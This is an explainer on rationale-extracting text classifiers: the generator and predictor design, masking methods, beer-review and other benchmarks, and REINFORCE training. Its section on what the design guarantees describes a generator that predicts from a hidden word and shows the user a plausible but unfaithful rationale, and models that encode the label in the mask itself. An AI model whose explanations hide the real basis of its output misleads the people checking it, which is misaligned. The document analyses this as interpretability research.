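# End-to-end generator and predictor models for rationale extraction

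## What a rationale-extracting classifier is

A rationale-extracting classifier is a text classifier that bases each prediction on a small part of the text and shows that part to the user. It consists of two neural networks. The first reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and the second receives only those words and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* with fields such as medicine in mind, where people who act on a prediction need to check its basis. The design was still in use ten years later in *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026), which builds both networks from the pretrained language model BERT.

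The standard example is a beer review. The reviewer calls the beer delicious, describes its colour, notes that it has little carbonation and compares its aroma to caramel, then gives five stars for look and four for smell. A model that predicts the rating for look should also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale. The rationale should exclude the remark that the beer is delicious, because that doesn't describe how it looks.

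The rationale, then, is the subset of the input words that the model selects and predicts from. A mask records the selection. For a text of $n$ words it is a list $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, with $z_t = 1$ if word $t$ stays and $z_t = 0$ if the model hides it. In the beer review the mask has a 1 at six positions and a 0 everywhere else. The network that reads the full text and produces the mask is the generator, and the network that turns the rationale into a label is the predictor. Both handle a word as a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. If $x$ stands for the vectors of the whole text, the model computes

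$$z = \mathrm{gen}(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{pred}(z \odot x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its mask value, so that a hidden word becomes a row of zeros. The share of words that the mask keeps is the selection rate. A full-text classifier is a comparable model without a mask, and its score is the yardstick for what the restriction costs in accuracy.

These names vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the predictor the encoder. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) uses "explainer" and "classifier", while *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "selector" and "predictor". Jacovi and Goldberg also write "highlight" instead of "rationale", because they think "rationale" suggests a human intent behind the selection. The two networks together are called a "select-predict model", a "rationalizer"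 or RNP, an abbreviation of the 2016 paper's title.

Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and sufficient. A rationale is sufficient if the predictor reaches nearly the same output from it as from the full text. Shortness is a proxy for interpretability, since they simply assume that a person can understand a brief selection, preferably one made of whole phrases. The two requirements conflict because the full text is always sufficient but useless as an explanation. Training therefore balances prediction error against penalties for long or fragmented selections.

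The model learns from the same reviews and ratings as an ordinary classifier, with no words marked as the right ones to choose. The only evidence that the generator chose well is that the predictor got the rating right. Earlier work used passages marked by annotators to make classifiers more accurate. Lei and colleagues did without such annotations because most applications don't have them.

### What the design guarantees

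Many other explanation methods score the words of a text during or after an ordinary prediction and display the scores as a heatmap. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that these scores can mislead because modern networks mix information between positions. By the time the network weighs the vector for "ruby", that vector may carry traces of every other word in the review, so a high weight on it does not show that "ruby" itself caused the prediction. A mask avoids this problem because it acts on the input before the predictor does any mixing. A word outside the rationale therefore contributes nothing to the predictor's computation, however complicated the predictor is. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

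Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a developer can use the extracted rationale to separate errors where the model selected the wrong part of the text from errors where it misjudged the right part. The two kinds of error need different repairs.

But the guarantee applies only to the predictor. The generator processes the full text, and why it selects one phrase over another is as hidden as the workings of any other neural network. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody can readily tell how the predictor gets from the rationale to the label.

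How much the first gap matters depends on how the generator uses the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a one-line film review whose writer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is an even more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", and that the generator has learned to imitate human highlights, which leave that word out. It can then predict "negative" from "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The user sees a sensible rationale, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg say that select-predict has then become "predict-select-predict", because the generator makes a first prediction that the user can't see.

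The mask can itself encode the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a model of the same family, on images of handwritten digits. The model classified 96% of the digits correctly while revealing only one pixel per image. A single pixel's value gives almost no information about the digit, but its position can identify it. The selecting network recognises the digit and picks a location that stands for it, and the predicting network learns the code. The paper also proves that, when the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, a penalty on the number of selected features makes such a code the best solution, with at most one feature selected.

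A related failure is to hide a feature that matters. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate in cold weather and on coffee and iced drinks in warm weather. Temperature matters every day, but two networks trained together can hide it on all warm days, because the blank in its place signals "warm".

The mask can leak information in text too, because words set to zero leave visible gaps. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right 69% of the time on film reviews with two classes, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news with four topics, where chance is 25%. The pattern of hidden words is therefore informative in ordinary text models, though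 far less so than the near-perfect code in the digit experiment, and these results do not prove that the predictor exploits it. The exclusion guarantee means only that the predictor had no access to the content of the hidden words; it may still have learned something from which words were hidden.

Certification of exclusion also does not make the selected words meaningful. Liu and colleagues show a review for which the model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance from a rationale that was a single full stop. They picked the example for effect, but it fully satisfies the guarantee.

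### Why training is hard

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each training step changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many thousands of times. This works only if a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the loss.

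When the generator either keeps or drops each word, the loss provides no useful gradient for its scores. Suppose the generator gives "ruby" a score of 0.60 and keeps every word that scores above 0.50. Raising the score to 0.61 leaves the mask unchanged, so the predictor receives the same words and the loss stays the same. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero, which doesn't indicate whether the score should be higher or lower. The loss changes only at 0.50, where it jumps and has no gradient.

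There is a way around this in principle. The generator can output probabilities, and training can minimise the average cost over all masks, each weighted by its probability. Lei and colleagues define their objective in this way. For a text $x$ with label $y$ it is

$$\sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, \mathrm{cost}(z, x, y),$$

where the cost combines the prediction error with the penalties on the mask. This average changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so it has a proper gradient. The catch is the size of the sum. Each word is either in or out, which gives $2^n$ masks for $n$ words. Three words allow 8 masks. An average review in the beer data has about 145 words and therefore some $4 \times 10^{43}$ masks, and in general each needs its own run of the predictor. Practical methods either estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks or replace the hard choice with something smoother.

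Jain and colleagues attribute the noise in the original training method to sampling, because any sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Dai and Goebel describe a "chicken and egg" problem early in training: the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, but the predictor needs useful words to become competent.

### Datasets and measures

Experiments in this field reuse a handful of English datasets. The sizes of the first five below come from *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021). The other sizes come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights.

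| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | Rate one aspect of a beer (here appearance) from a review | 80,000 | Sentences, in about 1,000 test reviews |
| Hotels | Judge one aspect of a hotel (here location) as good or bad | 12,000 | Sentences, in 200 test reviews |
| SST | Positive or negative sentence | 6,920 | None |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | None |
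| AgNews | Topic of a news item: science, sports, business or world | 120,000 | None |
| Movies | Positive or negative film review | 1,600 | Phrases |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 24,029 | Sentences |
| FEVER | Does a source text support or refute a claim? | 97,957 | Sentences |

The texts differ greatly in length. Jain and colleagues report an average of 17 words for SST sentences and 30 for AgNews items, while DeYoung and colleagues report about 300 for MultiRC passages and 774 for Movies reviews. A selection rate of 20% leaves three or four words of an SST sentence but about 150 words of a Movies review, so the same rate can make for very different tasks.

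Many results depend on BeerAdvocate, a collection of about 1.5 million beer reviews with star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and the beer overall. People who like a beer tend to like everything about it, and the ratings for any two aspects correlate at 63.5% on average, so a model could predict the appearance rating from a sentence about taste. To prevent this, for each aspect Lei and colleagues selected a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverge more. They left out taste because its rating still correlated too strongly with the overall rating.

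Papers evaluate these models with two groups of measures, the first of which concerns the predicted label. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts in the class that the model finds). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. For beer ratings, which are numbers, papers report the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of half a star. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, state the aim as doing as well as a system that reads the full text. Longer rationales usually make prediction easier, so a score means little without the selection rate.

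The second group compares the rationale with human highlights, word by word. Precision is the share of the selected words that are in the highlight, recall is the share of the highlight that the model selected, and token F1 is again their harmonic mean. In the beer review from the beginning, if an annotator marks the whole 22-word sentence about colour and carbonation and the model selects the six words about colour, precision is 100%, recall is 27% and token F1 is only 0.43. Short rationales score badly on token F1 wherever annotators marked full sentences, and Guerreiro and Martins warn of this for methods that pick scattered words. Precision has the opposite bias and favours short rationales.

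A token F1 of 1 is out of reach, since people disagree about highlights too. When DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with majority or existing highlights, they found a token F1 of 0.80 on Movies, 0.75 on MultiRC and 0.87 on FEVER. They also distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if the model relied on it. Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, so a model can match the annotators closely and still base its prediction on something else, as the film review about Iran illustrates.

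## How the generator and the predictor are built and scored

Lei and colleagues built both networks from recurrent layers, which process a text one word at a time and update a running summary, called the hidden state, at every word. Many later models use BERT instead, but the order of steps has stayed the same.

### The generator

The generator takes the word vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as input. In the beer experiments, these are 200-dimensional vectors learned from Wikipedia text and kept fixed during training, according to the settings that Bastings, Aziz and Titov reused in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*.

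Whether a word belongs in the rationale depends on the words around it. "Dark" describes the look of a beer in "pours dark" but its flavour in "dark chocolate notes". The generator therefore runs one recurrent layer forwards through the text and another backwards, so that the two hidden states at word $t$ together cover the whole review:

$$\overrightarrow{h}_t = \overrightarrow{f}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_t = \overleftarrow{f}(x_t, \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1}),$$

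$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(W^z[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b^z\big).$$

The brackets join the two states into one list, and $W^z$ and $b^z$ are parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

In the simpler of two variants, the generator decides about each word separately. The probability of a whole mask is then a product:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(z_t \mid x).$$

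The probability of selecting each word depends on the full text, but not on which other words are selected. Suppose "ruby" and "red-amber" are useful only as a pair, and each is selected with probability 0.5. Independent draws keep both words a quarter of the time, drop both a quarter of the time, and keep just one of them the other half of the time. Lei and colleagues note that this variant can't select phrases as units or avoid picking a word it has already picked elsewhere.

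Recurrent selection fixes this by going through the text in order and making each decision depend on the earlier ones:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) = \sigma\big(W^z[\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; s_{t-1}] + b^z\big), \qquad s_t = f_z\big([\overrightarrow{h}_t; \overleftarrow{h}_t; z_t],\, s_{t-1}\big).$$

The extra state $s_t$ records the selections so far. The probability of selecting "red-amber" can therefore rise to nearly 1 if "ruby" was selected and fall to nearly 0 if it wasn't. Because $s_t$ has only 30 numbers, the generator grows only from 323,000 parameters to 358,000.

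The update function $f$ is a recurrent convolution (RCNN), a unit that Lei and Barzilay had helped to develop in earlier work. It combines pairs of words that need not be neighbours:

$$\lambda_t = \sigma(W^\lambda x_t + U^\lambda h_{t-1} + b^\lambda),$$
$$c^{(1)}_t = \lambda_t \odot c^{(1)}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t) \odot W_1 x_t,$$
$$c^{(2)}_t = \lambda_t \odot c^{(2)}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t) \odot \big(c^{(1)}_{t-1} + W_2 x_t\big),$$
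$$h_t = \tanh\big(c^{(2)}_t + b\big).$$

Here $c^{(1)}$ is a fading average of single words, and $c^{(2)}$ adds the current word to that average, so "pleasant" and "color" can count as a pair even with other words between them. The gate $\lambda_t$ sets how quickly old content fades. Lei and colleagues chose this unit because, in a trial on full reviews, it used half as many parameters as the more common LSTM unit and predicted ratings slightly better.

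Later generators differ mainly in where the context comes from. DeYoung and colleagues put a bidirectional LSTM on top of BERT or fixed word vectors and compute one score per word. Dai and Goebel map BERT's vector for each word directly to two numbers, one for keeping the word and one for dropping it. Their generator selects each word independently given the text, as in the standard setup that *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes, so the recurrent variant has not become the norm. The generator in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, by Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), selects whole sentences. It joins BERT's vectors for a sentence's first and last tokens and computes one probability from them. This prevents broken phrases, but a rationale can't be shorter than a full sentence.

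### The predictor and the cost

The predictor of Lei and colleagues has two stacked RCNN layers, each with a 200-dimensional hidden state. It processes the rationale from left to right and computes the prediction $\hat{y} = \sigma(W^e h_n + b^e)$ from the last hidden state $h_n$. The loss is the squared error $\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2$, summed over aspects if the model predicts several at once. With star ratings scaled to the range 0 to 1, predicting four stars for the look aspect when the true rating is five gives an error of $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

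The full cost of a mask has two more terms:

$$\mathrm{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the number of selected words. The $\lambda_2$ term is the contiguity penalty, which is proportional to the number of switches between selected and unselected words. (The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are unrelated to the gate $\lambda_t$.) Bastings and colleagues call the two penalties $L_0$ and fused lasso, respectively.

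Take a text of ten words and two masks that each keep four of them, with $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$:

| Mask | Words kept | Switches | Sparsity penalty | Contiguity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011100100 | 4 | 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 |
| 0011110000 | 4 | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |

The scattered mask is the better choice only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.0012. These weights are the middle of the range Lei and colleagues tried on beer reviews, where $\lambda_1$ was 0.0002, 0.0003 or 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ was always twice $\lambda_1$. Keeping all 145 words of an average review adds a total penalty of 0.0435, slightly more than the squared error from getting the rating wrong by a full star.

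Neither penalty depends on which words the mask keeps. Four full stops in a row would receive the same penalties as four adjectives in a row, so only the prediction error can steer the generator towards meaningful words. The generator learns from that error indirectly, through masks sampled from its probabilities, whereas the predictor gets an ordinary gradient.

The penalty weights do not carry over from one task to another. For a question-retrieval task with a different loss, Lei and colleagues needed values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.008 and 0.015, at least twenty times as high. The penalties are plain counts, so a long text gets a larger penalty than a short one at the same selection rate. Jain and colleagues instead divide both counts by the length of the text.

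When the label is a class instead of a number, cross-entropy replaces squared error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class, so it is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. *Breaking Free from MMI* connects this loss to information theory. The mutual information between rationale $Z$ and label $Y$ is

$$I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

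the uncertainty about the label without the rationale minus the uncertainty that remains with it. The data determine $H(Y)$, and the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from $Z$ approximates $H(Y \mid Z)$. Lowering the cross-entropy thus amounts to a search for the rationale that carries the most information about the label. The equivalence depends on having the best possible predictor for each rationale, however, and a predictor in the middle of training is not that.

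### Ways of hiding words

In a recurrent predictor such as that of Bastings and colleagues, the mask replaces a hidden word's vector with zeros, as in the product $z \odot x$. In the RCNN equations above, $W_1 x_t$ and $W_2 x_t$ are then zero, so nothing about the hidden word enters the state. But the layer still takes a step at that position, and the old content fades a little. The final state can therefore depend on how many hidden words lie between two selected ones, which is one way the mask's pattern can leak to the predictor.

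BERT is a transformer. It holds one vector per token (a word or part of a word) instead of a running summary, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position receives a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions, and the weights are called attention weights. Dai and Goebel hide a word by zeroing its embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. The network then adds a vector for the token's position in the text, so here too a hidden word leaves a gap whose position is marked.

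Zero vectors may cause trouble in pretrained networks. Jain and colleagues suspect that they hurt training, especially when the lower layers stay frozen, as they did in their own experiments for lack of computing power. One remedy is to use a filler that BERT already has a vector for. During its original training BERT has to guess words behind a special mask symbol, and Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, put the embedding of that symbol where hidden words were:

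$$\tilde{e}_t = z_t\, e_t + (1 - z_t)\, e_{\mathrm{mask}}.$$

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a related model whose classifier trains on the full text. It blends words in the same way, but towards the padding token used to fill up short texts. Both formulas also work for mask values between 0 and 1, while deleting a word does not. But a word with a mask value of 0.5 is only half hidden, and the predictor is guaranteed to have no access to a word only when its mask value is exactly 0.

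Carton and colleagues compared the mask symbol with deletion, using human highlights as rationales. Their datasets were MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs in which one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the other. For a BERT classifier trained only on full texts, the mask symbol lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Deletion raised it on MultiRC, left it unchanged on FEVER and lowered it on E-SNLI. After training on both full and masked texts, the two methods gave nearly identical results, and both gave higher accuracy than the full text. A select-predict model always trains its predictor on masked text, so the choice of filler probably matters less there than when masking the input of a classifier that is already trained.

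Masking attention is another way to hide words. Paranjape and colleagues leave the vectors in place and set the attention to hidden sentences to zero. They apply the same mask in every layer of the predictor and in every head (a layer computes several mixes in parallel, one per head). If they masked only the last layer, information from the hidden words would already have reached the selected words' vectors in earlier layers. When the task includes a question about the text, they leave the question visible because the task can't be done without it.

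Deleting words and closing the gaps would remove the most obvious trace of the mask but leave others. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model from simple features of the rationale, such as its length and the number of commas, full stops, brackets and capital letters. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 57.8% of the time, modestly better than the 51.2% they got using the same features of the full text.

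### Why the mask has to come before the context

All these methods keep unselected words out of the predictor from its first layer on. Masking later hidden states instead would show the user the same selected words, but would not guarantee that the prediction depends only on those words. Suppose a review says that a beer's colour is "not good", and the model selects only "good". With a mask on the input, the predictor sees only "good" and will probably predict a high rating. If the mask acts on hidden states, the state at "good" may already contain information from "not", so the predictor can correctly output a low rating while the user sees "good" as the reason for it.

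This mixing starts in the first layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to the hidden vector at its own position. After one layer, the median contribution was 30.6%, so more than two thirds of a typical vector came from other tokens. The token at the same position was usually still the largest single contributor, and the mixing became strong from the third layer on.

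Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) chose not to mask the input in *You Only Forward Once*. Their model, YOFO, is a single pretrained network whose early layers process the complete text. Later layers remove tokens step by step, and the remaining tokens form the rationale. The researchers acknowledge that the model relies on the full text to predict. They argue that a rationale should support a prediction, and that requiring it to also produce the prediction is too strict.

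In preliminary experiments, they found that training went extremely badly when they multiplied hidden states by the mask. They attributed this to disrupted gradients, so they zero the attention to dropped tokens instead. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *MARE* that this deletion is incomplete because a dropped position still gathers content from the remaining tokens, even though no other token attends to it. MARE handles several aspects of a review in one pass, and this leftover content would mix them, so MARE blocks attention in both directions. In MARE, deletion still begins only after a set layer.

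Models that give up the guarantee match human highlights more closely. On beer appearance, YOFO reached a token F1 of 89.2% and MARE 92.5%, compared with 72.3% for the model of Lei and colleagues, all at selection rates of 17 to 19%. But these scores measure plausibility, and a surviving word in YOFO may get its influence from words that the user never sees.

### The 2016 results on beer reviews

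Lei and colleagues trained separate models for appearance, smell and palate and tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect of each sentence. They compared the generator with two baselines. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier over single words and word pairs, with the highest-weighted words and pairs used as the rationale. The other was an attention model, which computes a weight for every word and averages the hidden states with these weights. Its highest-weighted words were used as the rationale. All methods selected about the same share of the text.

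| Precision of the selected words | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, independent selection | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, recurrent selection | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Recurrent selection, rebuilt by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Selection rate | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |

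In an average review, 13% is about 19 words and 7% is about 10. The generator beat the attention model on every aspect, with the widest margins on appearance and palate. The rebuild by Bastings and colleagues nearly reproduced the scores. Recurrent selection added between 0.9 and 1.5 points over independent selection. Lei and colleagues also show the course of training for smell. Both variants chose badly in the first passes through the data, then improved quickly. The recurrent variant learned faster, but the two ended with similar results.

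Precision is a lenient test here because it checks only whether a selected word lies in a sentence about the right aspect. "The" or a comma in that sentence counts as much as "ruby". A high score shows that the generator found the right sentence, but not necessarily the words that justify the rating. The 96% precision that Lei and colleagues cite in their introduction is for appearance, and precision for palate is 16 points lower.

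Later papers report much weaker results for the same design. In the MARE paper, Jiang and colleagues list a precision of 72.0% for appearance at a selection rate of 11.9%, 70.5% for smell at 10.7% and 53.1% for palate at 10.0%. The selection rate for appearance is lower than in 2016, so longer rationales can't explain the drop there. However, the task had changed from predicting a rating to predicting a positive or negative label, with middling reviews left out. The rebuild that nearly matched the 2016 scores kept the ratings and the original settings, so the high precision may depend on that setup.

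### Retrieving similar questions

The other 2016 test used AskUbuntu, a forum for questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The predictor turns each question into a vector, and training pushes the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of random pairs. The data contain 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users marked as similar. For each of 400 test and development queries, the model ranked 20 candidate questions by similarity.

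The score is mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when similar questions are ranked nearer the top. For each query, the share of similar questions is computed from the top of the ranking down to each similar question, and these shares are averaged. If the similar questions are at ranks 1 and 4, the query's average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. MAP is the mean of this value over all queries. It doesn't use human highlights, so this test measures only whether the selected words can replace the question.

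| Text that the model uses | Share of words | MAP, development set | MAP, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Body only | 89.9% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Rationale, independent selection | 9.7% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| Rationale, independent selection | 19.7% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| Rationale, recurrent selection | 11.6% | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| Rationale, recurrent selection | 32.8% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

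Lei and colleagues treat the title as an upper bound, because titles on this forum are short summaries of the problem. They write that the rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5%, close to that of the titles, but this figure comes from the development set, which they also used to pick the run. On the test set, the same run scored 55.6%, 4.4 points below the titles and 2.6 points above the full bodies. Its rationales were hardly brief, since they kept a third of the words.

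Recurrent selection still beat the full bodies by 1.6 points when it kept around 10% of the text, or seven words on average. Some of these short rationales were fragments of error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help to find other people with the same fault. The independent variant's run that scored best on the development set did slightly worse than the full bodies on the test set.

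## Training the generator by random sampling

A typical beer review has too many possible masks to compute the average cost over all of them. Lei and colleagues draw a few masks at random, compute the cost of each, and adjust the generator's probabilities accordingly. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992 for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions. It is also called the score function estimator. According to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), several groups had already derived it in the 1960s, one of them for designing stable nuclear reactors.

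### From the average cost to a sampled gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the generator's parameters and $\phi$ for the predictor's. For one text $x$, the average cost is

$$J(\theta, \phi) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z).$$

The generator's parameters appear only in the probabilities. Once a mask is fixed, its cost depends on the words it keeps and on the predictor, but not on how likely the generator was to choose it. The gradient for the generator is therefore

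$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

This sum still has one term for every mask, and it isn't yet an average that sampling could estimate, because the probabilities have turned into their gradients. The derivative of a logarithm brings them back. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\, \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\mathrm{cost}_\phi(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

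The gradient is now an average over masks drawn from the generator itself, so $K$ sampled masks give an estimate of it:

$$\hat{g}_\theta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z^{(k)})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z^{(k)} \mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the sampled mask more probable. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each sampled mask becomes less probable, and the reduction is larger when the mask's loss is higher.

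The predictor's case is simpler because $\phi$ appears only in the cost:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi\, \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z)\big].$$

The predictor's gradient is the ordinary gradient of a classifier trained on randomly masked text. Lei and colleagues call the whole training procedure "doubly stochastic" because both the texts in each training step and their masks are sampled at random.

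For a single word the generator's update has a very simple form. Let $a_t$ be the logit of word $t$, the number that the logistic function turns into the probability $p_t = \sigma(a_t)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z \mid x)}{\partial a_t} = z_t - p_t,$$

which is $1 - p_t$ for a kept word and $-p_t$ for a hidden one. The sampled gradient for each logit is the cost of the mask times this difference, and ordinary backpropagation carries it from the logits to the generator's parameters. With recurrent selection the formula is the same, except that $p_t$ also depends on the choices already made.

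The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true gradient. The derivation is exact up to the sampling step. The estimate uses only the final cost from the predictor, so the predictor need not be differentiable. The review lists discrete functions and black-box simulators among the costs that the method can handle.

The beer model does not need that generality, because its predictor is differentiable. The predictor's gradient could show how the error would change if the mask let through slightly more of the word "ruby", but REINFORCE does not use this information.

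### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps for each batch, a small group of texts:

1. Run the generator on each text to get the selection probabilities.
2. Draw $K$ masks per text. With independent selection, this is one weighted coin toss per word.
3. Run the predictor on each masked text $z^{(k)} \odot x$ and add the sparsity and contiguity penalties to the prediction error to get the cost.
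4. Update the predictor: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \nabla_\phi\, \mathrm{cost}_\phi(z^{(k)})$.
5. Update the generator: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \big(\mathrm{cost}_\phi(z^{(k)}) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z^{(k)} \mid x)$.
6. Update the baseline $b$, if there is one.

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and both updates average over the texts in the batch. The baseline $b$ is a later refinement and is zero in the 2016 version.

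REINFORCE's training steps take little time. When Guerreiro and Martins timed several methods, one pass through the beer reviews took 40 seconds with REINFORCE and 75 seconds with HardKumaraswamy gates, a differentiable alternative. On IMDB, both took 120 seconds. REINFORCE is hard to use because its updates are noisy.

### Noise in a single choice

Suppose a text has one word, "ruby", which the generator keeps with probability $p = 0.5$. The loss is 0.1 if the word is kept and 0.5 if it is hidden, so the average loss is $0.1p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.4p$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so the true gradient for the logit is $-0.4 \times 0.25 = -0.1$. A training step against this gradient correctly raises the logit, since keeping the word gives the lower loss.

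REINFORCE only ever has one of two samples to work with:

| Sampled choice | Cost | $z - p$ | Estimate | Estimate with baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "ruby" | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| Hide "ruby" | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 |

The two estimates average −0.1, so the method is correct over many samples. But half the time the estimate is +0.05, and the step makes the generator less likely to keep "ruby" even though keeping it led to the lower cost. Because all costs are positive, every step makes the sampled choice less likely, and the generator learns only because higher-cost choices lose more probability than lower-cost ones.

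Subtracting a baseline of 0.3 from the cost repairs this. A cost of 0.1 becomes −0.2, so the sampled choice gains probability, while a cost of 0.5 becomes +0.2 and the choice loses probability. Both samples now give exactly −0.1. The subtraction doesn't change the average of the estimate, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big] = b \sum_z \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

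The probabilities of all masks add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled mask therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

A baseline equal to the mean cost removes all the noise in this example only because the probability is exactly 0.5. At 0.8, the mean cost is 0.18 and the true gradient is −0.064, but the two samples give −0.016 and −0.256. These estimates are still better than the +0.02 and −0.4 that the samples give without a baseline.

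### One score for hundreds of choices

A mask for a real review contains a choice for every word but has only one loss. Suppose a sampled mask keeps "ruby" and a comma, and the predictor gets the rating right. The loss is low, so the generator becomes more likely to select both, although the comma contributed nothing. It learns to favor "ruby" over the comma only over many samples, when some masks keep the comma without "ruby" and have a high loss.

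The one-word example shows how bad this gets when we extend it to the 145 words of an average beer review. Let each word again add 0.1 to the cost if the generator keeps it and 0.5 if not, with all probabilities at 0.5. The true gradient for each logit is still −0.1. The mean cost is now 43.5, and without a baseline the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 21.8, more than 200 times the gradient. Subtracting the mean cost brings it down to

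$$0.1 \times \sqrt{145 - 1} = 1.2,$$

which is still 12 times the gradient. It comes entirely from the random choices about the other 144 words. To reduce the noise to the size of the gradient, training would have to average over 144 masks of the same review.

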